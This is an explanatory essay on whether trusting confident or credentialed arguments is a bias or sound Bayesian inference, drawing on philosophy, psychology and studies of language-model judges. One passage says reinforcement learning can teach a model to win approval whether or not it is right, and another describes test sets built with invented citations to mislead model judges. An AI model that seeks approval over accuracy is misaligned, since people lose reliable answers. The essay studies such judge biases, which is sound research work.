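# Whether Being Swayed by Confidence and Authority in Arguments Is a Bias or Rational Inference

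## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People tend to find an argument stronger when the person making it sounds sure, holds a relevant title or writes with care, and language models that grade arguments have much the same tendency. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this is a bias, meaning a systematic error of judgment, or a reasonable use of the information at hand.

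Two hypothetical notes about a new blood-pressure drug give the same argument: three clinical trials followed 4,000 patients for a year, no serious side effects appeared, so the drug is safe. An anonymous author wrote the first note, which says the trials "seem to suggest" the drug is "probably" safe. A professor of clinical pharmacology signed the second, which states flatly that the drug is safe. A reader who trusts the signed note more has no extra information about the trials. Is that reader biased or making a rational inference?

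The *content* of an argument is the reasons and evidence it offers. A *cue* is any other feature of the argument, such as stated confidence, the speaker's credentials or careful writing. The *judge* is the person or model that reads the argument and decides whether its conclusion is right. The two notes have the same content but different cues, and in both cases the judge has to decide whether the drug is safe.

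People give three answers. On the *irrelevance view*, cues have no bearing on whether an argument is sound, so a judge who responds to them makes a mistake. On the *evidence view*, cues carry information about whether the conclusion is true, so responding to them is ordinary inference. On the *population view*, a cue carries information only relative to some group of speakers, so we can't tell whether the reader of the drug notes made a mistake without knowing who writes such notes and why.

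### Where the suspicion of cues comes from

The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook that Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole published in 1662, already warned against judging claims by the speaker's authority or manner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies*, they described a "sophism of authority", the habit of believing people because they are old, experienced or nobly born. They also described a "sophism of manner", and warned that grace, fluency and seriousness are not necessarily marks of truth.

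In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke gave the appeal to authority its Latin name, *argumentum ad verecundiam*. He described a speaker who cites people of such reputation that disagreeing with them looks immodest. He contrasted this with the argument *ad judicium*, which draws on the foundations of knowledge and probability and is the only one of his four kinds of argument that he thought brings real instruction. Locke's complaint was narrower than the tradition that grew out of it. He never called the appeal to authority a fallacy, and his vocabulary ("dignity", "breach of modesty") fits social rank better than expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "appeal to modesty" as the better translation. Locke's objection applies to a reader who believes the pharmacologist because contradicting a professor would be rude, but it may not apply to one who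 believes her because she has probably looked at the trial data.

Textbook writers later turned Locke's category into a fallacy. Irving Copi's influential *Introduction to Logic* (1961) lists *ad verecundiam* as a fallacy of relevance, one of eighteen informal fallacies in the book. The usual textbook definition still allows appeals to real experts, since the error is trusting someone who is not an authority, or is an authority on something else. In 1970 the logician Charles Hamblin attacked the textbook treatment of fallacies as "debased, worn-out and dogmatic", and much modern work on fallacies starts from his criticism.

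AI researchers have adopted this vocabulary. Developers now use language models as judges to grade answers and to supply the reward signal that trains other models, so it matters what influences their verdicts. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six models for twelve biases, including one they named authority bias: giving more credit to statements from authority figures "regardless of actual evidence". In their test, a model compares two answers. The researchers then have another model invent a book citation, attach it to the weaker answer and repeat the comparison. If the verdict changes, they count the judge as biased. Other researchers, including Kumar and Chopra (2026) in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, have since reported the same kind of sensitivity under the same name. The survey in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also reports that model judges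 mark down answers that express uncertainty.

Ye and colleagues' test applies the irrelevance view in an experiment, and for some questions that view is hard to dispute. One of their examples supports the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 with a reference to an invented book on algorithms. The claim is false with or without the reference, and any competent judge can check this. The drug notes are harder because the reader cannot rerun the trials. Inside the experiment, citations carry no information because the researchers attach them without regard to merit, but the judge has no way to detect this. Outside the experiment, a writer who cites a book may well have looked something up. A changed verdict therefore shows only that the judge responds to citations. Calling that response a bias requires a further premise, either that citations are uninformative where the judge normally works or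 that the judge could and should have checked the answer itself.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The evidence view rests on probability theory. The cognitive psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat the strength of an argument as a matter of how far it ought to move a judge's degree of belief. For that they use Bayes' rule, which is easiest to work with in odds. Let $C$ be the claim that the drug is safe and $E$ something the judge observes. Then

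$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\neg C\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

The left side is the odds of the claim after the observation, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, illustrates the last case with a drug that nobody has tested. "No side effects have been found in trials" is then true whether the drug is safe or dangerous, so it is not evidence either way.

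A note gives the judge two observations, its content $A$ and its cues $K$. Applying the rule twice gives

$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(A\mid C)}{P(A\mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(K\mid C, A)}{P(K\mid \neg C, A)}$$

The first two factors are the same for both drug notes, and the dispute is only about the last one. Under the irrelevance view, judges should in effect set that factor to 1.

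Here is an example in which the style's likelihood ratio is not 1. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, 1:1, that the drug is safe, and that trial results like these are twice as probable for a safe drug as for a dangerous one. The content then moves the odds to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. Suppose also that every note with this content is either signed with a title and confident, or anonymous and hedged. Of 100 writers whose conclusion is right, 60 use the signed, confident style; of 100 whose conclusion is wrong, 20 do. That style has a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3, which raises the odds to 6:1, or about 86%. The hedged, anonymous style has a ratio of 40/80 = 1/2, which lowers the odds to 1:1. In this population, a judge who stays at 67% after reading either note has ignored the evidence in its style.

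### The same cue among different speakers

The likelihood ratio of 3 came from an assumption about who writes drug notes, and it could be different for other writers. *Cue validity* is how well a cue separates right from wrong claims in a given population of speakers, measured by its likelihood ratio there. If a marketing agency writes the notes and pays a professor to sign every one, right and wrong conclusions carry signatures equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at odds of 2:1. If the agency saves its professors for the weakest cases, so that 20 in 100 of the right notes and 60 in 100 of the wrong ones carry a signature, the ratio is 1/3. A signature then lowers the odds to 2:3, a probability of 40%, so it should make the judge more doubtful of the conclusion.

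Researchers sometimes deliberately build test sets in which wrong answers sound more authoritative than correct ones. For the tests in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a language model rewrites wrong answers with invented citations and academic jargon, and rewrites correct answers to sound casual and hedged. A judge that favors scholarly prose will do badly on these tests, but its score doesn't show whether that preference makes it less accurate on unaltered answers.

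We can estimate how much the choice of population matters from the results of Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*. They gave four language models multiple-choice questions and, in some runs, added a sentence stating that a subject expert had chosen a particular option. With a filler sentence in its place, the models answered 49.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy dropped to 30.0% when the expert had picked a wrong option and rose to 84.9% when the expert had picked the right one. If the expert is right with probability $p$, the models' accuracy with the hint is $84.9p + 30.0(1-p)$, which exceeds 49.9 once $p$ is above roughly 0.36, a low threshold for an expert. The estimate is crude because the researchers drew the wrong options at random, and real experts' mistakes are probably more tempting. Ravikiran and Vohra say that their study does not settle when deference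 is rational.

The population view is perhaps best seen as the evidence view with its condition made explicit. Hahn already distinguishes authority based on relevant expertise, which is likely to be highly informative, from authority based on power, which need not be connected to truth. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, turn this condition into a test by measuring whether a model is swayed more by reliable sources than by unreliable ones, rather than whether it is swayed at all.

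*Calibration* is the match between how confident speakers sound or say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated pharmacologist is right nine times in ten when she says she is 90% sure. Poor calibration makes confidence less useful as a cue, but not necessarily useless. Speakers who are right 80% of the time when they say "certain" and 60% of the time when they say "fairly sure" are overconfident, but their "certain" is still a better sign than their "fairly sure", and a judge who knows their habits can adjust for them. If they say "certain" about everything, the word has a likelihood ratio of 1.

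### What "bias" can mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. Researchers call a judgment biased when it falls short of a standard, but they do not all use the same one. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) treats the psychologist's and the statistician's notions of bias separately. The standards that matter for arguments and cues such as confidence and authority are logic, Bayesian updating, and accuracy in a given environment.

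Logic is a poor standard for judging the drug notes. It evaluates an argument by its premises and conclusion, so it treats a signature that changes the verdict as a source of error. But neither note's conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, since patient 4,001 might have a heart attack. As Hahn points out, logical validity depends only on structure, and "no side effects appeared, so the drug is safe" has the same structure whether researchers have run one trial or fifty, and whether the trials were careful or sloppy. Someone who judged only by validity would reject both notes and could not prefer fifty trials to one. That standard would fault the reader of the signed note, but it would also fault almost everyone who has ever taken a medicine.

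By the standard of Bayesian updating, a judge is biased when a cue moves its beliefs by more or less than the likelihood ratio warrants. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to small language models that answer four-option questions. Suppose a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The likelihood ratio for the option it names is then $r \div \frac{1-r}{3}$, or $3r/(1-r)$. This is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 1 for one that guesses at chance (25%), and 0 for one that is never right. Two of the models moved toward the suggested option even when the prompt described the source as right 25% or 0% of the time. Assumptions about how reliable sources usually are can't justify this, because the prompt stated how reliable this source was. A judge who ignores the 90% source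 also departs far from the standard.

Bayes' rule keeps a judge's beliefs consistent with one another but does not supply the beliefs to start from. A reader who is convinced that signatures have a likelihood ratio of 3 can apply the rule correctly to the marketing agency's notes and still end up wrong. This is the reason for the accuracy standard, which counts a habit as a bias if it makes the judge right less often, among the arguments the judge actually meets, than some other habit the judge could have had. Psychologists call the two standards *coherence* and *correspondence*. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, sets out Kenneth Hammond's claim that verdicts on people's competence depend on which standard the researcher picks.

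Researchers disagree about whether coherence or accuracy should take priority in judging rationality. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that coherence rules, including Bayes' rule, are of limited value for deciding whether behaviour is rational, partly because there is little evidence that breaking them harms people. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, David Thorstad argues that beyond a certain point, changes that make a thinker's judgments more accurate often make them less coherent. Hahn, by contrast, defends Bayes by arguing that "good argument" needs an independent standard if it is to mean more than "argument that people happen to like".

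The accuracy standard can also diagnose a judge's errors in more detail than a single score does. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias of a model judge as poor calibration on a recognisable group of cases. For example, a judge that favours answers from its own model family is overconfident about those answers. For cues, this would mean checking whether the judge's confidence in signed or confidently worded arguments exceeds the rate at which such arguments are right.

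Whether the reader is right to triple the odds on seeing the pharmacologist's signature therefore depends on the standard. By the standard of logic, it is an error. By the Bayesian standard, it is correct if the reader believes the likelihood ratio is 3. By the accuracy standard, it is correct only if the ratio is in fact close to 3 among the people who write such notes.

For language models, the answer depends on how developers train them. A model first learns to predict text from hundreds of billions of words, most of them written by people (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*). It can therefore absorb whatever links that text contains between tone, credentials and correctness. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, approve of. This can teach a model to win approval whether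 or not it is right.

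## The probability argument that expertise and confidence are evidence

On the evidence view, an author's name or confident tone can have a likelihood ratio other than 1, which means it can change how probable a claim is. Hahn and Oaksford first prepared for this argument by extending a general point to all fallacies, that the form of an argument does not determine its strength. If they are right, we cannot dismiss an argument merely because it appeals to authority. Hahn and other colleagues then worked out how the source of an argument enters Bayes' rule.

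### The same form can be weak or strong

The argument from ignorance is a textbook fallacy, and Hahn and Oaksford use the standard example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares this with the claim that a drug is safe because the medical journal *The Lancet* has reported fifty studies that found no side effects. Both arguments infer a conclusion from a lack of contrary evidence, but only the one about ghosts seems foolish. *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) makes the same point about circular arguments and slippery slopes. The classic bad examples share their structure with arguments that people widely accept, so the fault must lie in the content of the examples.

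We can compare the two arguments using rough numbers. If ghosts exist, almost certainly nobody has proved they don't. If they don't exist, there is still perhaps a 99% chance that nobody has proved it, because nobody has a test that would settle the matter. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. For the drug, suppose that a single study misses a dangerous drug's side effects 90% of the time and never finds side effects in a safe drug. One clean study then has a ratio of 1/0.9, about 1.1, which is not much better than the ghost argument. Fifty independent clean studies have a ratio of $1/0.9^{50}$, about 194.

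Hahn and Oaksford add that in a slippery slope argument, it also matters how much the audience cares about the outcome. Even if legalising cannabis were equally likely to lead to more heroin use and to more people listening to reggae, the heroin use would be a better reason not to legalise it.

The argument "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid, but it is worthless by the same measure because it changes no one's belief. In *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, Godden and Zenker (2016) call the size of the change in belief an argument's *force*, and the reader's resulting belief its *strength*. An appeal to authority has force if its likelihood ratio is above 1. Whether it is above 1 depends on the authority and can't be determined from a list of argument forms. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) tested whether people's ratings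 of three fallacies respond to the factors that matter in the Bayesian account.

### How a source's reliability enters the calculation

Hahn, Harris and Corner propose a model with three variables, each with two values. $H$ is whether the claim is true, $Rel$ is whether the source is reliable, and $Rep$ is whether the source reports evidence for the claim. They draw the model as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Arrows run from $H$ and $Rel$ to $Rep$. No arrow connects $H$ and $Rel$, which amounts to assuming that learning whether the source is reliable would not, by itself, change how likely someone thinks the claim is.

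Readers rarely know whether a source is reliable, so they have to average over the two possibilities, weighting each by its probability:

$$P(Rep\mid H) = P(Rep\mid H, Rel)\,P(Rel) + P(Rep\mid H,\neg Rel)\,P(\neg Rel)$$

The same sum with $\neg H$ in place of $H$ gives the probability of the report if the claim is false. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{P(Rep\mid H)}{P(Rep\mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(Rep\mid H, Rel)\,P(Rel) + P(Rep\mid H,\neg Rel)\,P(\neg Rel)}{P(Rep\mid \neg H, Rel)\,P(Rel) + P(Rep\mid \neg H,\neg Rel)\,P(\neg Rel)}$$

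Reliability no longer appears on the left side. The source and the message are now combined into what Hahn and colleagues call "just another likelihood ratio", which the judge can put straight into Bayes' rule. On this account, it makes no sense to count the message as evidence but dismiss the source as irrelevant, because the message has no definite likelihood ratio until the judge assumes something about the source. A judge who "ignores" the source has in effect assumed that it is fully reliable.

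Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.6, and a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source reports at random, so it endorses any claim half the time. If the claim is true, the probability that the source endorses it is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If the claim is false, the probability is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a reader who was 50% confident in the claim should be 80% confident after the source endorses it.

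A stronger message from that source can't take this reader above 80%, because the example assumes that a reliable source's word is perfect evidence and the remaining doubt is entirely about the source. The table shows how the reader's belief approaches the limit as the evidence gets stronger. The reader starts at 50% in every row, and the first three ratios come from Hahn and colleagues' plot of the effect.

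| Likelihood ratio of the evidence if the source is reliable | Belief if the source is certainly reliable | Belief if it is reliable with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 (0.9 against 0.4) | 69% | 63% |
| 9.9 (0.99 against 0.1) | 91% | 75% |
| 99 (0.99 against 0.01) | 99% | 79% |
| Unlimited (1 against 0) | 100% | 80% |

The formula multiplies reliability by the evidence, so the effects of a better source and better evidence aren't additive. Raising the ratio from 9.9 to 99 adds eight points of belief with the certain source and four with the doubtful one. Hahn and colleagues also found an interaction between source and content in two experiments.

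Strictly, the ceiling applies to the ratio and not to the final belief. A reader who was already 90% sure would reach 97% after the same report. The ceiling also depends on what unreliable sources tend to say. If $r$ is the probability that the source is reliable and $q$ is the probability that an unreliable source would make this report anyway, the highest possible ratio is

$$1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)\,q}$$

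With $r = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the ceiling is 4. If a newsletter calls every drug safe when it is unreliable, $q$ is 1 and the ceiling drops to 2.5, so its claim can raise a reader's confidence that a drug is safe from 50% to at most 71%.

So if the reader doubts that the pharmacologist reports trials accurately, describing thirty trials instead of three won't help much. A second, independent source would help more. Two independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16, which is enough to raise the reader's probability from 50% to 94%.

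Stated confidence can be evidence in the same way. Suppose that reliable sources state their conclusions flatly 70% of the time and unreliable ones 35% of the time, and that tone depends on nothing else. A flat statement then raises the probability that the source is reliable from 0.6 to 0.75, and a hedged one lowers it to about 0.41. The report's likelihood ratio becomes 7 if the source sounds sure, which brings the reader to 88%, and about 2.4 if it hedges, which brings the reader to 70%. In this example, tone is evidence about the drug only because it indicates how reliable the source is. It would lose its value if unreliable sources sounded sure as often as reliable ones, as they may once they have something to gain.

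The content of a claim is also evidence about its source. If the source from the illustration makes a claim that the reader thinks only 10% likely, the reader's belief in the claim should rise to about 31%, but the probability that the source is reliable should fall from 0.6 to about 0.23, because an unreliable source was much more likely to say such a thing. Hahn and colleagues cite the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who had worked out how content affects perceived reliability. But content can also raise our opinion of a source. Hahn and colleagues note that the more thorough and structured a new acquaintance's argument is, the more of an expert we take that person to be. Careful writing could therefore be evidence of expertise even when the reader cannot assess the claims themselves.

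What a source leaves out may also matter. Hahn and colleagues discuss a reference letter for a university applicant that contains only the sentence "James is punctual and polite". When the writer is in a position to judge James's academic ability, the failure to mention it is evidence against him and should lower the reader's estimate of his chances. The same letter from someone who could not judge his ability should barely change that estimate.

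The source matters most when the listener is unsure to begin with. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, describe a woman who urges a friend to invest in her company, and a third person who objects that she is a sociopath. They compare this with a doctor who tells a patient to give up smoking, and someone who objects that the doctor smokes. Only the first objection seems reasonable, which Oaksford and Hahn trace to what the listener already knows. The patient knows that smoking is harmful, while an outsider knows little about the company. If discrediting a speaker reduces the likelihood ratio of her report from 4 down to 1, a listener who started at 50% should drop from 80% back to 50%, while one who started at 99% should drop by less than one point.

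### Expertise and trustworthiness as separate variables

A source may be unreliable because she doesn't know the truth or because she doesn't tell it. The network in *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) therefore has separate variables for expertise and trustworthiness. The paper starts from the philosopher Douglas Walton's scheme for such arguments, whose critical questions include whether the speaker is an expert in the right field, whether she is personally reliable, and whether other experts agree. Harris and colleagues suggest that expertise and trustworthiness may be enough when only one speaker is involved.

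Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, uses a similar model and writes out the calculation. There are now four kinds of source to average over:

$$P(Rep\mid H) = \sum_{e}\sum_{t} P(Rep\mid H, e, t)\,P(e)\,P(t)$$

Here $e$ is either "expert" or "not expert" and $t$ is either "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy". The sum for $\neg H$ has the same form.

A simplified case shows what each variable does. Suppose that an expert knows whether the claim is true and a non-expert guesses, while a trustworthy source reports what she believes and an untrustworthy one reports the opposite. Write $e$ for the probability of expertise and $t$ for the probability of trustworthiness. The sums then reduce to

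$$\frac{P(Rep\mid H)}{P(Rep\mid \neg H)} = \frac{0.5 + e\,(t-0.5)}{0.5 - e\,(t-0.5)}$$

Trustworthiness determines the direction of the update. Above 0.5 the report counts in favour of the claim, and below 0.5 it counts against it. Greater expertise makes the update larger in either direction. A source with $e = 0.8$ and $t = 0.9$ has a ratio of about 4.6, which falls to about 1.4 if her expertise is only 0.2. If her expertise is 0.8 but her trustworthiness is 0.2, the ratio is about 0.35, and her endorsement should make the reader doubt the claim. Credentials are therefore no reason to believe a speaker whom the reader expects to lie. A reader who knows that a source is lying can believe the opposite of what the source says, and this is a better guide to the truth when the liar is knowledgeable than when the liar is ignorant.

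People don't seem to think about dishonest experts in quite this way. In 2015, Madsen asked 252 American voters how likely different kinds of politician would be to support a good policy and a bad one. On average, they gave a trustworthy expert an 80% chance of supporting a good policy and a 23% chance of supporting a bad one, a ratio of about 3.6. For a trustworthy non-expert the ratio was about 1.4. The answers for trustworthy politicians look much like the simplified case. But the ratio was about 0.58 for an untrustworthy expert and 0.25 for an untrustworthy non-expert, so the voters treated the non-expert's support as stronger evidence against a policy. They may have read "expert" and "trustworthy" as general marks of a good politician. Or they may have expected untrustworthy, ignorant politicians to be drawn to bad policies, which is a consistent belief and might be true.

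### The objection that experts are barely better than chance

These calculations show how a judge should use a reliable expert's opinion, but they don't show that experts are reliable. In 2013 the philosopher Mizrahi argued that expert judgments are not reliable. He also held that an expert's judgment is evidence for a claim only if expert judgments are reliable, and concluded that arguments from expert opinion are weak.

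He supports the second premise with experiments on decision-making, forecasting and diagnosis, in which experts often did no better than novices and sometimes little better than chance. He says nobody would trust a watch that gets the time right 55% of the time. He limits the argument to cases in which the expert's word is the only reason to believe the claim. Where other evidence exists, he thinks we should "cut the middleman" and appeal to the evidence itself.

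Mizrahi wrote in 2018 that his critics had missed the main question of why an expert's say-so counts as evidence at all. By his account, Seidel (2014) concentrated on his examples and called him a "radical sceptic about expertise", although Seidel agreed that an argument from expert opinion is weak unless the expert's word makes the claim significantly more likely. Hinton (2015) took up objections to the argument and called Mizrahi "confused". Walton, whose *On a Razor's Edge* (2014) is about evaluating arguments from expert opinion, complained that Mizrahi had ignored other premises that such arguments normally contain. Mizrahi replied to all of them that no number of extra premises or critical questions can answer the main question.

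He is right that someone has to justify this, and the Bayesian account can do so only with facts about experts. But the account also shows that his first premise is stricter than necessary, because a source's reports are evidence whenever their ratio is above 1, with no further threshold of reliability to pass. On a yes-or-no question, an expert who is right 55% of the time has a ratio of 55/45, about 1.2, so one such opinion should move a reader from 50% to only 55%. If ten such experts reached the same answer independently, their combined ratio would be about 7.4 and the reader should be 88% sure. Real experts read the same journals and are seldom independent, so ten of them would provide weaker evidence than this. Mizrahi was still defending the first premise in 2019 against Botting, who had singled it out as the problematic one.

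The watch is an odd example, because 55% is close to chance only when there are two possible answers. A twelve-hour dial has 720 minutes. If a watch shows the right minute 55% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the likelihood ratio for the minute it shows is $0.55 \div (0.45/719)$, or nearly 880. Someone with no other idea of the time would be foolish to ignore it. Similarly, a doctor who is right 55% of the time when choosing among twenty possible diseases is an excellent source.

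The comparison with novices is more damaging to the evidence view. Suppose experts and novices are both right 70% of the time on some kind of question. A report from either then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so the expert's title adds nothing. A reader who trusts the signed drug note more than the anonymous one is relying on the title, so comparisons of experts with novices matter for whether that reader is making a mistake. But they matter only for questions like those the researchers studied, since a pundit's record on elections is poor evidence about how well a pharmacologist reads trials.

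In the 2018 paper, Mizrahi adds that experts are no more immune to cognitive biases than novices. He cites judges influenced by arbitrary starting figures, doctors whose decisions change with the wording of the options, and philosophers whose moral verdicts depend on the order of the cases. But the evidence he surveys is more mixed than his conclusion. In one of the studies he lists, clinicians showed less confirmation bias than students, and in another, fingerprint examiners resisted some misleading suggestions better than novices. Even if experts and novices make the same kinds of error, experts could still be right far more often.

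There is some tension in Mizrahi's position too, because most of his readers cannot repeat the experiments he cites and accept them largely on the word of trained researchers. He could fairly reply that published studies offer data as well as conclusions, but readers still have to trust that the researchers collected the data honestly.

The remaining question is about numbers and has to be settled field by field. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based* (2022) takes this approach, using empirical studies of what makes experts reliable to rework Walton's questions and put them into a Bayesian network. It is less clear that people choose their experts by estimating anything. *The emergent basis of expert trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025) uses simulations to show how some individuals can come to be treated as experts through exchanges that involve no inductive reasoning.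 If human communities work this way, people could widely defer to experts whose records no one has checked.

### Whether the probabilities can excuse any response

Critics can also object that Bayesians are free to choose the probabilities, and that almost any response to an argument looks rational under some choice. In a classic type of experiment, for example, a researcher draws coloured chips from a bag and participants estimate which mixture of colours the bag holds. People typically change their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that participants may not fully trust the researcher, who has often fixed the draws in advance. This may well be true, but assuming distrust would justify underreaction almost anywhere, and assuming enough trust would justify overreaction.

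Hahn and Oaksford reply that this freedom is limited. Two people with different starting beliefs may end up unequally convinced, but they must still agree on which of two arguments is stronger unless they also disagree about the evidence itself. Enough suitable data will bring their beliefs together, as long as neither began at exactly 0% or 100%. But a reader who never finds out which of the drug notes were right receives no such data.

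They also answer critics, including Walton, who object that nobody has exact probabilities in mind when judging an argument. The person judging can use five rough levels from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", or ranges, and then check whether the conclusion holds when the numbers change. Godden and Zenker add that the probabilities need only be as precise as the situation requires.

A researcher can also remove the freedom to adjust the probabilities by collecting them before seeing the responses. Madsen asked his 252 voters to rate the trustworthiness and expertise of five presidential candidates and to answer the questions about politicians in general. The voters then estimated how likely an unnamed policy was to be good if a particular candidate supported or attacked it. Madsen fixed the starting belief at 50%, which left no number to adjust afterwards. The mostly Democratic sample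 rated Donald Trump at about 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. With these averages and the averaged answers about politicians, the formula gives a policy he supports a 31% chance of being good, which matches the voters' average estimate. Over all the candidates, the model accounted for 82% of the variation in average answers. For individual answers, it accounted for only 46% of the variation when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when the candidate attacked it.

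This is good evidence that people, taken together, respond to sources in line with their own beliefs about them, but it does not show that those beliefs are accurate.

To find out whether a cue deserves the weight that judges give it, researchers have to measure its ratio among real speakers. If the earlier example's 60 in 100 and 20 in 100 were counts from random samples of writers, the 95% interval around the ratio of 3 would run from about 2 to about 4.6. A reader whom the content had brought to odds of 2:1 should then end up between 80% and 90% sure, and readers can reasonably differ within that range. But a reader who becomes 99% sure on seeing the signature has treated the ratio as about 50, and one who ignores the signature has treated it as 1. The counts are evidence against both, whatever they believed about signatures beforehand.

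## Whether cues still count once the argument can be checked

The reader of the drug notes relied on the signature because they could not rerun the trials. A reader who could check everything might not need a signature. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) stated this idea as a claim about probability.

### When the reasons make the name redundant

Yudkowsky describes a listener, Arthur, who hears surprising claims about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Neither gives any reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely and Charles's 10%. Arthur then hears two claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's argument has obvious leaps, and Arthur again gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%.

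Arthur then learns that Barry and Charles present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have similar credentials. Yudkowsky holds that David keeps his large advantage over Ernie, but that Barry now has at best a minor one over Charles. Learning someone's credentials still leaves their reasons relevant, but once the reasons are fully known, the credentials hardly matter.

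He explains the asymmetry by the order of causes. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts come to believe them by seeing those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore connected to the truth only through the argument. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs on some nights and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night gives a 9% chance of a slippery pavement, and someone who knows that the sprinkler is on gives 90%. Adding that it is night leaves the figure at 90%, because darkness makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. A fact *screens off* a cue when, for someone who knows the fact, the cue carries no further information about the claim. Yudkowsky's conclusion is that

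$$P(\text{truth}\mid \text{argument}, \text{expert}) = P(\text{truth}\mid \text{argument})$$

In the odds formula for the two drug notes, this means setting the last factor, $P(K\mid C,A)/P(K\mid \neg C,A)$, to 1. Yudkowsky starts from the premises of the evidence view and reaches the conclusion of the irrelevance view, but only for a reader who knows the whole argument and can follow it.

The equation requires *conditional independence*, which means that among claims backed by the same argument, experts endorse true and false ones equally often. Suppose 100 notes, each on a different drug, describe the same kind of trial results, and 70 of the drugs are safe. If pharmacologists would sign 60% of the notes on safe drugs and 60% of those on dangerous ones, a signature is no evidence of safety. But they may have heard of a fourth trial that the notes leave out, and so sign only 40% of the notes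 on dangerous drugs. The signed notes then cover 42 safe drugs and 12 dangerous ones, so a signature raises the probability of safety from 70% to 78%.

Yudkowsky concedes this exception. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence she used doesn't remove that advantage. He adds that judging a step in an argument may require intuitions that come only from decades of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, although he has found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

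The first person to comment on the essay thought the exceptions covered nearly every case. Few people, on this view, ever present a full technical argument to an audience able to follow it, and the arguments they do give are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that people by default give authority too much credence where they can partly evaluate the argument. Seventeen years later another commenter argued the opposite about popular cranks, whose audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and a partial check may well miss it. All three are arguing about how reliably readers can check an argument, which is a quantity we can include in the calculation.

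### A check that makes mistakes

After reading an argument, a reader knows only their own verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose a reader accepts 90% of arguments whose conclusion is right and 30% of those whose conclusion is wrong, so that acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that 80% of the right arguments and 30% of the wrong ones sound confident, so that a confident tone has a ratio of 8/3. If the tone doesn't affect the reader's mistakes in checking, the ratios multiply. A reader who starts by giving the conclusion a 50% chance of being right raises that to 75% after accepting the argument, and to 89% (odds of 8:1) after also taking the confident tone into account.

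| Arguments that the reader's check accepts | Belief after the check | Belief after the check and a confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 50% | 73% |
| 90% of right ones, 30% of wrong ones | 75% | 89% |
| 90% of right ones, 10% of wrong ones | 90% | 96% |
| 99% of right ones, 1% of wrong ones | 99% | 99.6% |
| All right ones, no wrong ones | 100% | 100% |

The tone is worth 23 points to a reader who can't check the argument, and its value falls gradually to zero as the reader's checking becomes perfectly reliable. A competent but fallible reader therefore has less reason to attend to tone, but still has some.

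Taking tone into account makes this reader's yes-or-no verdicts only slightly more accurate. Someone who believes every argument that passes the 90/30 check is right 80% of the time. Someone who also uses tone does best to believe only the confident arguments that pass, since a hedged one that passes is just 46% likely to be right, and this raises accuracy to 81.5%. Tone mostly helps the reader judge how sure to be of each verdict.

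The reasoning so far assumes that tone doesn't affect the check, but confident prose may also make a reader less careful. Suppose that the check now accepts 96% of the right confident arguments and 60% of the wrong ones, so its ratio drops to 1.6. After a confident argument passes, the reader should be about 81% sure it is right, but a reader who still uses a ratio of 3 will be 89% sure. This is *double counting*, because the reader treats the tone as evidence and also, without noticing, lets it loosen the check.

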